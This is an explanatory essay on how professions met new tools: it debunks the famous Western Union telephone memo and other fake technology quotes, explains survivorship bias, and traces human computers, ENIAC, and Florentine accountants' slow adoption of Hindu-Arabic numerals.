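# New tools and the professions that doubted them: the historical cases and what they suggest about AI

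## What is the claimed pattern, and are its best-known stories true?

Skilled workers have often faced new tools, as scribes did with the printing press, clerks with the adding machine, surgeons with anaesthetics, and mathematicians with the electronic computer. Historians have studied several of these cases closely, and a short version of them circulates in business books, conference talks and, increasingly, arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) in mathematics, medicine and law. In that version, experts call a new tool flawed or trivial and resist it, and some decades later it has remade their profession. People who tell the story usually draw a lesson from it for today's doubters.

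The account combines three claims: that experts underrated the tool early on, that they resisted it, and that it went on to remake their profession. A historian can test the first by comparing experts' predictions with what happened. Resistance is conduct, such as refusing to learn the tool, voting to ban it or lobbying against it. If the tool did remake the profession, its members' daily work, numbers and pay should have changed. Any one of the claims can fail while the others hold. A union may fight a machine because it thinks the machine is good enough to threaten its members' jobs. Surgeons may dismiss an instrument but still use it when patients ask for it. A whole occupation can also adopt a tool without being remade by it, as clerks did with the ballpoint pen.

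### Professions, tasks and jurisdiction

A profession is an occupation, such as pharmacy, whose members claim special knowledge and some control over who may do the work. Most professions have a professional body, a modern association or licensing board that sets their standards. A state medical board in the United States, for instance, can take away a doctor's licence. Guilds were chartered trade associations in medieval and early modern Europe that set rules for entry, methods and prices. A town's weavers' guild, for example, might decide how many looms a master could run. Critics of modern professional bodies sometimes call them guilds, mostly as an insult.

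In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott used the word "jurisdiction" for the set of tasks that a profession has won the recognised right to perform. In most countries, for example, pharmacists may dispense prescription medicines but grocers may not. Abbott argued that professions hold these rights against rivals, and win or lose them in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace. One of his cases is the personal troubles of Americans, which people once took to the clergy, then to neurologists, and later to psychiatrists. A new tool can threaten a profession's jurisdiction by putting a reserved task within reach of outsiders. An expert who objects that the results are unsafe may be judging quality, defending a jurisdiction, or both, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone.

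Jurisdictions consist of tasks, which are single pieces of work such as typing a letter. An occupation is the changing bundle of tasks that one kind of worker does. Secretaries once spent hours typing and now spend more of their time on calendars and travel. Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs to a tool, as distinct from a change in how the remaining work is done. Push buttons displaced lift operators, but a carpenter with an electric drill still drills the holes. Machines also displaced human computers, people employed to calculate by hand or with a desk machine, for example to work out the positions of planets for an observatory.

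Complementary change is the retraining, reorganisation and further invention that a new tool needs before it brings much benefit. A clinic that buys a records program, for example, gains little until its staff have learned to use it and no longer rely on paper forms. In mathematics, a formal proof is one written so that a computer program can check every step. A textbook might remark that the square of an odd number is obviously odd, but a formal proof has to derive this from the definitions.

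### Why a list of vindicated inventions proves little

Stories about doubted inventions are unusually prone to survivorship bias, the error of drawing a rule from the successes without counting the failures. People seldom tell stories about a device that experts rejected and everyone then forgot. Similarly, old houses tend to look better built than new ones partly because the badly built old ones have fallen down.

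A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 200 new tools reach professions, 20 prove transformative, and experts dismissed 15 of those 20 and 135 of the other 180.

| Invented example | Proved transformative | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismissed it | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Experts did not dismiss it | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Suppose experts dismiss 150 of 200 new tools, and 20 of the 200 succeed, including 15 that were dismissed. The success rate is 10% both for the dismissed tools (15 of 150) and for the rest (5 of 50), so in this example an expert's dismissal doesn't help predict whether a tool will succeed. A writer who studies only the 20 successes would find that experts had dismissed three quarters of them, and could mistake this for a law of history without noticing that experts had dismissed three quarters of the failures too.

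If the experts had instead dismissed only 5 of the 20 successes, with the other 180 tools as before, their judgement would have been fairly good. Dismissed tools would have succeeded 5 times in 140, under 4%, and the rest 15 times in 60, or 25%. There would still be five stories of experts who dismissed a tool that succeeded. To learn whether dismissal is a good sign, a bad sign or no sign, one needs the success rates among dismissed tools and among the rest, and a list of vindicated inventions gives neither rate.

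The arithmetic also leaves out the effect that experts' verdicts can have on the outcome. Investors and officials ask experts for advice before they spend money, so some tools may have failed because experts dismissed them.

### The Western Union memo

Even the successes on the usual list need checking, and the most popular is the telephone. According to the story, Alexander Graham Bell and his backers offered his patents for $100,000 in 1876 to the Western Union Telegraph Company, the giant of American long-distance communication. A committee then advised the company's president, Chauncey Depew, against buying them, in a memo that speakers have enjoyed ever since. The committee calls the transmitted voice "very weak and indistinct" and doubts that the device will ever carry recognisable speech over several miles. It considers the plan to put telephones in every city "idiotic on the face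 of it", and asks why anyone would use one when he could send a messenger to the telegraph office. It sees no reason to entertain outsiders who don't understand the real problems, since the company's own electricians made all the significant improvements in telegraphy. It accuses Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's chief backer and later his father-in-law, of "wild-eyed imagination", and dismisses the device as "hardly more than a toy".

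The memo is a later fabrication. Wondermark's *True Stuff*, a web series on old complaints about new things, reports a search that found no mention of the memo in newspapers from 1876 to 1900, and none of its wording in any document up to 1950. Depew was not president of Western Union. He was a railroad lawyer who joined its board in 1881, and the president in 1876 was William Orton. Phil Lapsley, who writes about the history of telephone hacking, did much of the research into the memo's origins. It seems to have first reached print in 1968, when Richard Levine published it in a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Levine told Lapsley in 2011 that he had combined two similar versions. One had circulated among engineers in the Boston area in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and Levine had seen a framed copy on an office wall. The other came from the files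 of Carlton Tucker, an MIT professor who taught a class on telephone systems. Nobody knows where those copies came from. In 1976, an article in *IEEE Spectrum* called the memo suspect and suggested it might be a joke, an honest attempt at reconstruction, or a muddled memory of something that did happen to Depew.

Something similar did happen. Depew (1922), in *My Memories of Eighty Years*, told how Hubbard offered him a sixth of the invention for $10,000. Depew was tempted and consulted his friend Orton, who had a high reputation as an electrical expert. Orton said that there was nothing in the scheme "except as a toy", and that if it had any value, Western Union owned an earlier patent by Elisha Gray that made Bell's worthless. In a 1926 newspaper interview, quoted by Wondermark, Depew added that Orton came to his house that night to talk him out of it again. Depew declined the offer, and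 in old age he reckoned that this had cost him at least $100 million.

These are an old man's memories of a conversation more than forty years earlier, and the dates do not quite fit, because Wondermark places the conversation in late 1876 but has Western Union buying Gray's patent in 1877. Depew is not the only source for the word "toy", which the historian David Hochfelder (2002), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, traces to George Prescott's 1884 book on the telephone. The main witness to the refusal is Thomas Watson, the mechanic who built Bell's first instruments. Watson (1913), in *The Birth and Babyhood of the Telephone*, recalled that Western Union's president turned down all the Bell patents at $100,000 "somewhat contemptuously". According to Hochfelder, Hubbard's letters suggest that talks ran from October 1876 to December 1877, although the company's letterbooks contain nothing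 about them before February 1878. An offer and a refusal are therefore very likely, but the famous $100,000 price depends on Watson's memory.

Western Union's conduct fits the legend poorly. The company spent about $1 million on telegraph and telephone patents while Orton was president, from 1866 to 1878. In 1875 Orton invited Bell to its New York laboratory and offered him the help of its electricians. After the refusal, the company began building its own telephone. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *American Speaking Telephone Company* reports that an agreement of 17 November 1877 pooled Thomas Edison's telephone patents with those of Gray, the professional inventor whose description of a telephone had reached the Patent Office only hours after Bell's. According to *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History*, Edison's improved transmitter gave the new American Speaking Telephone Company a strong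 selling point, while Bell's side had installed only 3,000 telephones by the end of that year. Bell's company sued in 1878, and the two sides settled in November 1879, before any court ruled. Under the terms given in Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*, Western Union left the telephone business and handed over its exchanges in 55 cities in return for 20% of Bell's rental revenue for 17 years.

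The refusal was also less foolish in 1876 than it looks now. Western Union earned most of its money from short commercial messages and could already send four at once on a single wire. In a January 1878 letter that Hochfelder cites, Hubbard himself doubted whether anyone could make a valuable instrument under the 1876 patents; the useful features were in those of 1877. Wondermark attributes part of the refusal to Orton's hatred of Hubbard, who had lobbied Congress for a government telegraph to compete with Western Union. But Hubbard's papers, which Hochfelder cites, show the two men on friendly terms and dining at Orton's home.

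Orton did underrate the telephone, at least in the form Bell first had it, but he hardly resisted it, since his company was in the business within about a year. The episode is also no evidence about a profession, because Orton was the head of a firm, and the telegraph operators, whose work the telephone might have changed, play no part in it. He may have believed Bell's device was a toy when he advised Depew, but he was also a competitor with good reason to keep money away from Bell, and on that occasion he succeeded.

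### Five computers, no home computer, and the death of painting

Like the memo, other famous quotations about technology are doubtful. Bott (2005), in *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes*, reports that Kevin Maney of *USA Today* checked about half a dozen much-repeated remarks by technology leaders and found only one genuine.

One doubtful story is that Thomas Watson, who built IBM, or his son estimated in 1943 that the world had a market for about five computers. Maney, who wrote a biography of the father, doubts that he ever said it. In *Our Daily Bleg*, Fred Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, found no printed version earlier than a 1981 book of misguided predictions. He cites an IBM explanation that traces the quote to a shareholders' meeting in April 1953. Thomas Watson Jr. told the meeting that the company had taken its plan for one machine, the IBM 701, to some 20 likely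 customers, hoping for five orders, and had received 18.

Ken Olsen, who ran the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a leading maker of smaller computers, supposedly declared in 1977 that no individual had any reason to keep a computer at home. *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (O'Toole, 2016) traces the line to *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 collection of failed predictions, which cites a 1982 interview with David Ahl. Researchers have found no report of the remark dating from 1977. Ahl was hardly a neutral witness, since he had worked for DEC and, as *Creative Computing* (1984), the magazine he founded, suggests, had urged it to sell a personal computer in about 1974. By Ahl's account, Olsen told a meeting that he did not see why people would want computers at home, and the plan lapsed without being formally rejected. Olsen later said that he had objected to a computer that ran the household,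 down to recording what people took from the refrigerator, and that his own family had used computers at home. Snopes accepts this explanation.

Both versions may be partly true. DEC had considered home computers by 1969. *A Congeries on the Computer-in-the-home Market* (Bell, 1969) is a memo to the company's Operations Committee from its engineer Gordon Bell, who had seen the department store Neiman-Marcus promoting a kitchen computer, thought it useless, and wanted DEC to do better. Ahl's account, if accurate, describes a company president rejecting a product in a private meeting, not making a public prediction. TechRadar nevertheless ran the line as a quote of the day in *There is no reason for any individual to have a computer*.

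The remark attributed to the painter Paul Delaroche differs from the others because it overrates the new tool. On seeing one of Louis Daguerre's first photographs in 1839, he is supposed to have cried that painting was dead from that day. Stephen Bann (2001), in *Photographie et reproduction gravée*, traces the sentence to a book that Gaston Tissandier published in 1874, eighteen years after Delaroche died, and judges it apocryphal. Delaroche had probably seen the new pictures by the end of 1838, and in January 1839 the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot told the Academy of Sciences that Delaroche admired them and expected artists to learn from them about the fall of light. Delaroche then wrote to François Arago, the astronomer promoting the invention, and called it "an immense service rendered to art", in a letter quoted in Newhall's *Eighteen Thirty-Nine* (1990). The Barnes Foundation still introduced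 the line as something he proclaimed in its exhibition of early photographs, *From Today, Painting Is Dead* (2019), though it admitted that the story sounds far-fetched.

In the same letter, Delaroche did make a forecast that failed, but it was a reassuring one. He wrote that engravers had nothing to fear from the process and would use their art to make copies of its images. Arago left that passage out when he presented the invention. At the time, the most admired way of reproducing art was fine line engraving, in which a craftsman cut a copy of a painting into a copper plate by hand. One celebrated plate had taken seven years. The trade prospered into the 1860s, but in 1858 and 1859 a photograph of the engraving after Delaroche's *Marie Antoinette* sold in Britain for 12 shillings, while the engraving itself sold for 40. Line engraving eventually disappeared, while painting survived.

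### What a documented case must contain

A usable case needs a dated judgement, a named judge, the judge's reason, and a record of what happened afterwards. The date matters because early tools change fast. Elisha Gray wrote to his attorney in 1875 that Bell's talking telegraph was scientifically interesting but that "it has no commercial value at present". Without the date, the remark looks like a blunder, but Gray was right when he wrote it. By Watson's account, Bell's instrument did not carry a complete, intelligible sentence until March 1876. Gray himself filed for a telephone early that year. The quotation comes from American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, which gives no reference for it and takes other quotations from *The Experts Speak*, so anyone who wants to build on it should find the original letter first.

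If readers know who judged the tool, they can ask what he knew and what he stood to gain, and those questions weaken Orton's "toy" remark somewhat. The outcome has to cover the people in the trade as well as the tool, and failures as well as successes. Otherwise the count will be wrong in the same way as it was for the 200 invented tools.

Anecdotes leave out people's reasons more often than anything else. In 1983, according to an extract that O'Toole had found online but not yet checked in print, Olsen told *Business Week* that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business" because users wanted to share files and to have more than one person on a system. Olsen was right about what his customers needed, but they got it by linking personal computers into networks.

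## What happened to the people who calculated for a living?

People who calculated for a living were called computers, and they lost their work to the machines that now have that name. Scientists had employed people to calculate since at least the 1750s, when three French astronomers divided the arithmetic for predicting the return of Halley's Comet. The largest offices employed one or two hundred people or more in the first half of the twentieth century, according to Shell-Gellasch (2006), a review of David Alan Grier's history of the occupation, *When Computers Were Human*. Electronic computers replaced these offices within two decades of the Second World War.

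Electronic machines don't fully account for the closing of these offices, despite what those dates suggest. The largest office, in New York, had lost most of its staff before any electronic machine could have done their work, and an aeronautical laboratory in Virginia was still hiring human computers in 1967.

### How a room of people did one calculation

A planner with some mathematical training broke a long calculation into single operations and laid them out as columns on a worksheet. Each worker filled in one or two columns and passed the sheet on, and someone else then repeated the work as a check.

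Suppose that engineers measure the air pressure at 50 points on a model wing in a wind tunnel, and do so with the wing tilted at 20 different angles. They now have 1,000 readings. They want to turn each into a pressure coefficient, which lets them compare tests run at different speeds:

coefficient = (reading − pressure of the undisturbed air) ÷ dynamic pressure

The dynamic pressure depends on the density of the air and the square of its speed. If it is 400 pounds per square foot, the undisturbed air is at 2,116 and one reading is 1,960, then subtracting 2,116 from the reading gives −156, and dividing that by 400 gives −0.39. The minus sign means suction, which on the top of a wing helps to hold an aircraft up. The whole job takes 1,000 subtractions and 1,000 divisions. At 20 seconds each, one person would need about 11 hours and four people less than three.

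Repeating every calculation as a check doubles the work to 4,000 operations. This catches a mistyped digit, but if the planner wrote the wrong dynamic pressure at the top of the sheet, both workers will copy it and get the same 1,000 wrong answers. Drawing the graph helps catch some other errors, because pressure usually changes smoothly along a wing and a single bad value stands out.

In 1935, five women formed the first computer pool at the Langley Memorial Aeronautical Laboratory in Hampton, Virginia, and took over calculations that the engineers had been doing themselves (McLennan and Gainer, 2012, *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*). The laboratory worked for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which later became part of NASA. The computers read pressures off photographs of liquid-filled tubes, ran the calculations with slide rules and desk machines, and plotted the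 results. Once the results had been checked, the engineers used them to design the next test.

According to Physics Today's *What it took to be a NASA computer* (2017), some people at NACA had objected to the pool because they thought the calculating machines the women would need were too expensive. The objection soon faded, and according to a 1942 document that McLennan and Gainer cite, a computer could do more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day.

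### The Mathematical Tables Project

In New York, planners divided the work into much smaller tasks. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), a New Deal agency that gave jobs to the unemployed, started the Mathematical Tables Project in early 1938. The project produced tables of functions such as logarithms and exponentials, so that scientists could look up values instead of calculating them. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, points out that the project existed to keep people busy on something useful, so speed was not the main aim.

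At its peak the Mathematical Tables Project had about 450 staff and was the largest computing organisation in the world, according to *Prehistory*, an official history by NIST, the successor to the project's scientific sponsor. Most of the workers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did division. Many did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall told them that black plus black made black, red plus red made red, and a sheet with one of each should go to Group 2.

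Gertrude Blanch, who designed these methods, had a doctorate in mathematics from Cornell but had been unable to find a lasting job as a mathematician. According to Rankin's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*, she spent 14 years in clerical jobs and rose to office manager before she went to university full time.

Blanch soon found that having two or three people compute every number was not enough. In *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an essay for the Mathematical Association of America, Grier explains that people who use the same method on the same problem tend to make the same mistakes. Blanch therefore had the workers subtract each number in a finished table from the next, then repeat this with the results until they reached a row that should have been constant. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 have differences of 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, and the differences of those are 2,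 2, 2, 2. If someone writes 17 instead of 16, the last row becomes 2, 3, 0, 3, which shows the supervisor where to look for the error.

The table of natural logarithms that Roegel studied gives sixteen decimal places. The planners began with a table from 1778, found errors in it, and extended it with simple steps. For a large prime number n they used

ln n ≈ ½[ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] + 1/(2n² − 1)

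The numbers on either side of a large prime are both even, so the workers could find the logarithms of those numbers by adding the logarithms of their smaller factors. To get the prime's own logarithm, they added the two results, halved the sum and made a tiny correction. The project then checked its values against most of a separate British table by comparing sums of ten values at a time, and found no error in either table.

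Scientists nevertheless looked down on the project, mainly because of who worked there. Grier describes a member of the National Academy of Sciences who argued that mathematicians were successful people and the poor were not, so the poor could not be scientists. He wanted the government to spend the money on student fellowships. Other mathematicians left Blanch's letters unanswered, and visitors copied her methods without crediting her. But the project also had distinguished supporters, including the physicist Hans Bethe and the mathematician John von Neumann. The project's tables were accurate, which is good evidence that the Academy member was wrong.

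The WPA closed in 1943, and the project carried on with fewer people, doing war work such as navigation tables. The National Bureau of Standards' *Activities in Applied Mathematics 1946-1947* (1947) lists 48 staff in July 1946 and 60 a year later, after the project took over a Navy computing group. Neither the critics nor electronic computers caused the drop from 450. ENIAC, the Army's new electronic computer, was busy in 1946 with ballistics and nuclear weapons calculations.

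Electronic machines played a part in what came next. The same report describes a plan to shrink the project, by then the Bureau's Computation Laboratory, from 61 staff-years to 47 starting in fiscal year 1949, while the Bureau acquired three electronic computers. In March 1948 the council that set the programme authorised negotiations for three Univacs, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Projects and Publications of the National Applied Mathematics Laboratories* (1948). In May the laboratory's chief and several of its staff attended an open forum on whether to move it out of New York. The council then voted money for computing in Washington and left the Bureau to find funds for the New York office. By the end of June the Bureau had found only a promise of about $40,000, according to its report for that quarter.

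Some of the staff moved to Washington in 1948. Blanch went to Los Angeles, where she was training a new computing unit for the Bureau, and another Bureau unit had just hired Maryland students part-time. So the Bureau was still adding human computers that year, but outside New York.

### Were the doubts about ENIAC sound?

ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, grew out of the Army's shortage of human computers. Each combination of gun and shell needed its own firing table, which told gunners how high to aim to hit a target at a given distance. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a Communications of the ACM article on the decline of mathematical tables, puts a table at about 3,000 entries, each taking one person one or two days. At that rate, a team of 200 women with desk machines would have needed three to six five-day weeks to finish one table, and the Army wanted many. The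 Moore School of Electrical Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania ran a computing office for the Army. It also had a differential analyser, a mechanical device that traced a shell's path in 15 to 20 minutes but less precisely than a person.

In April 1943 John Mauchly, Presper Eckert and John Brainerd of the Moore School proposed ENIAC, an electronic machine for the job. *The Electronic Computers, Part 3* (2017), a blog history, describes the scepticism of the National Defense Research Committee, which advised the government on wartime research. The Moore School was not an elite institution, and even RCA, a radio giant, had struggled to build fairly simple electronic counters. George Stibitz, who advised the committee on computing, thought ENIAC would take far too long to build to be useful in the war. He had a stake in the matter, since he had designed calculating machines at Bell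 Telephone Laboratories that used relays, the electrically operated switches in telephone exchanges.

Other critics said that a computer built from vacuum tubes, the glass valves used in radios, could never work reliably. The historian Paul Ceruzzi reports in *Faster, Faster*, the ENIAC chapter of his book *Reckoners* (1983), that people took this argument very seriously in the 1940s. Physicists already used tubes to count particles, but they could tolerate an occasional missed particle, while a single lost digit could ruin a calculation. The risk of failure also rose with the number of tubes, and ENIAC, planned with 5,000, ended up with about 18,000. If a tube lasted 3,000 hours on average, a machine that size would lose six every hour.

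Stibitz was right about the schedule. The team was supposed to finish by September 1944, but ENIAC was not fully working until November 1945, after the war had ended. The cost rose from a planned $150,000 to $486,804, the total given in U.S. Army Ordnance's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961). Stibitz's advice was sound for a wartime adviser who had to decide whether to assign scarce engineers to this machine or to something that would help sooner.

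The critics who doubted ENIAC's reliability were right that its tubes were the weak point. Tube failures caused 90% of its interruptions, according to the Army's history. Unlike relay computers, it could not run unattended overnight. It also had trouble at first after it was moved to the Army's proving ground at Aberdeen, Maryland, in 1947. The Army's history says it was running again by August of that year, but *The Electronic Computers, Part 3* says it did no useful work there until after an overhaul finished in March 1948.

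But the critics overestimated the problem. Eckert ran the tubes well below their rated power, never switched the machine off, and mounted the tubes in units that staff could quickly swap. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC tube change*, a caption to a photograph from about 1950, reports that the staff learned to fix a fault in 15 minutes and that the machine lost one tube every day or two. Six failures an hour would have been at least 140 times that rate.

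The Army's history also lists 80,223 hours of successful operation for ENIAC from 1946 to 1955. That figure can hardly measure useful work, because it covers nearly every hour between the machine's dedication and its final shutdown, and ENIAC was disassembled for part of 1947. The history's other figure, about 100 trouble-free hours a week near the end, is easier to believe. ENIAC could do a lot in that time because it computed a shell's path in 20 seconds, though setting up a new problem at first took a day or more.

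Paul Gillon, the Army officer who backed ENIAC, expected "formidable opposition" but got the project authorised. To limit its risks, he insisted on proven counting circuits when the engineers wanted to use a promising new kind of memory, and he had the new memory developed under a separate contract.

None of these doubters was a human computer. The Moore School recruited some of its own human computers to set up ENIAC's switches and cables, including Jean Jennings, who later did important work in computer design. According to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, every ambitious maker of mathematical tables also wanted an electronic computer in the 1950s, and publishers brought out more tables in that decade than in any before it. But anyone with a computer could calculate a value when they needed it, and by the 1970s few new tables were appearing.

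The best-known story about distrust of electronic computers concerns John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth. In the film *Hidden Figures* (2016), Glenn wants Katherine Johnson, a mathematician who began at Langley as a human computer, to check the machine's numbers before he flies. Evans (2017), in *Hidden Figures No Longer*, tells a similar story and says people still did not fully trust the machines in the mid-1960s. But Glenn flew in February 1962, and Evans cites no source. McLennan and Gainer say Johnson calculated trajectories for Glenn's flight but do not mention his request. If the story is true, as it may well be, Glenn wanted a second calculation from someone he trusted before risking his life, which was a reasonable precaution with a new machine.

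### Where the workers went

By 1946 Langley had trained about 400 women, including those who had already left, and placed them in sections across the laboratory. The job paid badly for the qualifications it required. McLennan and Gainer report that junior computers started at $1,440 a year in a grade that the civil service called "subprofessional", while men with similar degrees often started as junior engineers on $2,600. But the alternatives for women were often worse. Rowena Becker had earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina before she joined in 1942.

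Langley moved to machines gradually. In 1947 it acquired a computer from Bell. McLennan and Gainer call it the "Bell Electronic Computer", but according to *Reckoners* the machines that Stibitz built at Bell between 1939 and 1946 used relays, so this one was probably electromechanical. The women who worked as human computers under Sara Bullock kept their jobs and learned to program it with punched tape. Elsewhere in the laboratory, others continued to calculate by hand for another two decades or more.

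Dorothy Vaughan went from calculating by hand to programming. She was a mathematics teacher when Langley offered her $2,000 a year in 1943, more than twice her teaching salary. She joined the West Computers, a segregated section of African American women, and became its head in 1949. When demand for hand calculation fell and put her job at risk, she moved to a new division that worked with electronic computers. There she became an expert in FORTRAN, a programming language whose compiler many programmers had at first distrusted. She retired in 1971.

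Christine Darden had already studied programming in college when she arrived at Langley in 1967, when it still hired people as computers. After five years without a promotion, she transferred to research on sonic booms, earned a doctorate and became an engineer in supersonic aerodynamics. She was held back by a job grade that offered few promotions, not by a machine taking her job. Mary Jackson, one of the West Computers, had become an engineer in 1958, but only after struggling to get permission to attend classes at a school that did not admit African Americans.

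These careers are weak evidence about the typical worker. McLennan and Gainer name about a dozen Langley computers, several of them hired after 1946, and drew partly on interviews, which over-represent people who stayed for decades or did well afterwards. Many others had come only for the war. Nobody can tell from this record what share of the 400 became programmers, changed jobs or stopped working, or how their pay changed. Telephone operators were far more numerous and are easier to trace.

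The New York workers are even harder to trace, apart from some of the mathematical staff. Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun, who worked on the project, edited the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions* (1964), which Grier thinks is probably the best-selling mathematics book ever. Blanch was cleared by a government investigation into her loyalty and finished her career as a senior scientist for the Air Force. Ida Rhodes, who helped to run the project, recalled spending much of her day caring for workers with tuberculosis, polio, epilepsy and physical disabilities. She believed the project had given them confidence and a team to belong to. Few of the hundreds who only added and subtracted appear by name, and what they did after 1943 is mostly unknown.

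### Could human computers have resisted?

Human computers had very little power to keep the machines out. Calculating required no licence, and computers did not set the standards for entry to the job. At Langley the civil service set the examination and the pay grades, and in New York the WPA hired people because they were unemployed. In Abbott's terms, the computers had no jurisdiction. Engineers had given them the calculations in 1935 and could later move the work to a machine without asking anyone's permission.

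McLennan and Gainer describe no union or association of computers at Langley. The closest thing to organised opposition in the Bureau's reports is the forum of May 1948, which was about the laboratory's move from New York. Computers who disliked the machines would have left few records without an organisation to speak for them, so the lack of recorded protest does not prove that they welcomed the change.

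Table makers had a journal, *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation*, founded in 1943. But it was for people who planned and used tables, and it also covered the new machines. In 1959 it became *Mathematics of Computation*.

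## Did accountants resist new ways of reckoning, and what became of their work?

Human computers had no organisation that could have kept machines out of their offices, but the money-changers of Florence had a guild, and in 1299 it told members how to write in their account books. Popular histories treat that rule as a profession's ban on a better tool, the digits 0 to 9. Accountants later encountered adding machines, electronic computers, spreadsheets and AI. People who took part in the introduction of computers and spreadsheets remember much delay but very little opposition.

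### What the money-changers forbade

Medieval merchants in western Europe wrote numbers in Roman numerals and calculated on a counting board, a table or cloth marked with lines. A counter on a line stood for one, ten, a hundred or a thousand, and a counter between two lines stood for five, fifty or five hundred. When a place filled up, the user cleared it and put one counter in the next. The number of counters that filled a place could vary, which suited money that did not go up in tens. To add 7 shillings and 9 pence to 5 shillings and 8 pence, a clerk combined the pence to get 17, swapped 12 of them for a shilling, and read off 13 shillings and 5 pence.

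In *Introduction of Arabic numerals in European accounting*, Durham (1992) disputed accounting historians' long-held view that Roman numerals caused clumsy sums and muddled books. He argued that clerks did their arithmetic with counters on a board and used the numerals only to record the result, which was easy because the letters matched the counters. He also pointed to surviving Roman-numeral accounts in double entry, which records every transaction as both a debit and a credit. He knew of no evidence that medieval clerks ever calculated directly with Roman numerals.

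Hindu-Arabic numerals, the digits 0 to 9, came to Europe from India by way of the Arab world. European scholars knew them by the eleventh century. In 1202 Leonardo of Pisa, better known as Fibonacci, finished a long Latin book that taught readers to calculate with the numerals and applied them to problems of trade.

In 1299 the Arte del Cambio, the Florentine guild of money-changers, barred its members from entering payments or receipts in their books "by abacus". They had to write them openly and in full, in letters. The guild repeated the rule in 1300, 1313 and 1316. The essay *The Algorists vs. the Abacists* opens by describing the rule as a ban on Arabic numerals. Conti (2023) reads it the same way in *Chiffres arabes et logiques administratives*, a study of Bologna's tax records.

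Durham doubted that the guild had the new digits in mind. "Abacus" was by then a general word for calculation, and he thought the guild may have wanted to stop members from recording a sum as a drawing of the counters on the board, which anyone could change by adding a dot. The rule comes between a ban on usury and a requirement about notaries, so he took it to be meant to prevent fraud.

The schoolbooks of the time give some support to the traditional reading. The oldest surviving Italian "abacus" manual dates from about 1290. Such manuals taught the new digits almost exclusively, so a Florentine banker could well have understood "the letter of the abacus" to mean digits such as 1, 2 and 3.

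The guild's reasons are even less certain. Modern writers often say the guild feared that a cheat could easily alter the new digits, for example by turning a 0 into a 6, but the guild gave no such reason. A clerk can also turn VII into VIII with one stroke, and Durham doubted that Arabic numerals were easier to falsify than Roman ones. He thought the guild more likely wanted to keep out a practice that bankers in Pisa accepted, though he called this speculative. Another suggestion is that the rule arose from rivalry between merchant guilds during the city's factional wars.

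On any of these readings, the guild regulated what members wrote in their books but left them free to calculate however they liked. The rule also does not show that bankers thought the new digits were flawed or trivial. A lender's books could be evidence in a dispute, so a guild might reasonably insist on a notation that customers and courts could read. In the fourteenth century, the University of Padua similarly required booksellers to mark prices in plain letters, not in "ciphers".

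### Merchants adopted the digits, slowly

Bookkeepers treated Roman and Arabic numerals differently for a long time. In the late fourteenth century, the Pisa branch of the Datini company, an international trading firm, used Roman numerals for the entries in its accounts and Arabic ones in the bookkeeper's notes. Conti found the same division in sixty registers that Bologna's officials kept between 1347 and 1434. The registers meant for the city's archive mostly used Roman numerals, with Arabic ones for page numbers, totals and the zero that marked an empty column. In working notebooks, some officials used Arabic numerals for nearly everything. The Medici bank began to use Arabic numerals in its amount columns in 1439.

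The best evidence on how the digits spread comes from *Figuring Out* by the economic historian Raffaele Danna (2021), which uses a database of 1,280 practical arithmetic texts that more than 340 authors wrote between 1202 and 1600. All the texts use Hindu-Arabic numerals, and most apply them to commerce. Only 4 date from the thirteenth century and 41 from the fourteenth, against 225 from the fifteenth and about 1,000 from the sixteenth, when printers could produce editions cheaply. The earliest texts come from central Italy, and the spread northwards took more than two centuries.

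Manuals are an indirect measure, since a merchant can use a method long before anyone prints a textbook on it. Danna so treats them as a cautious estimate, and notes that Italian merchants used the digits in northern Europe for at least two centuries before manuals appeared there. Old manuscripts are also more likely than printed books to have been lost, which exaggerates the rise.

The manuals do show what merchants wanted from the digits. Around 1339 the Florentine teacher Paolo dell'Abaco set a problem about a dealer who buys silver in Avignon at 75 soldi for a mark of 8 ounces and takes it to Genoa. Genoese ounces are lighter, so the same silver weighs 8¼ ounces there. To break even on each Genoese mark of 8 ounces, the dealer must charge

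8 × 75 ÷ 8¼ = 72 soldi and 8 8⁄11 denari

with 12 denari to the soldo. Roman notation had symbols only for fractions based on twelfths, so it had no ready way to write eight elevenths. Merchants met such fractions constantly. Danna, in *The spread of Hindu-Arabic numerals among practitioners in Italy and England*, explains that Italian firms kept their books in a unit of account that differed from the coins in people's purses. A bookkeeper therefore had to convert every cash payment at a rate that kept changing.

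Italian cities set up "abacus schools" to teach this arithmetic to boys of about 11 to 13. Florence, where the guild had made its rule, became the leading centre, with more than 70 known teachers in over 20 schools. The teachers formed a new occupation, and by 1316 those in Milan and Venice had a separate membership within the merchants' guilds. According to tax records, they earned about as much as shopkeepers and small merchants. There is no sign that the digits put anyone out of work, and Danna thinks that merchants kept using the counting board alongside written arithmetic, choosing whichever was more convenient.

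Durham and Danna disagree about why the change came. Durham found no medieval merchants complaining about their arithmetic, and he argued that if better notation had been enough, Roman numerals would have disappeared before Fibonacci was born. He gave more weight to cheap paper, printing and changes in education. Danna credits the needs of merchant-bankers. *Mathematics of currency and exchange*, a study of arithmetic at the end of the thirteenth century, also argues that the higher levels of banking were already using the new methods to prepare tables of exchange rates. Much of the disagreement arises because Durham looked mostly at ledgers, while Danna finds the digits much earlier in rough work and the classroom.

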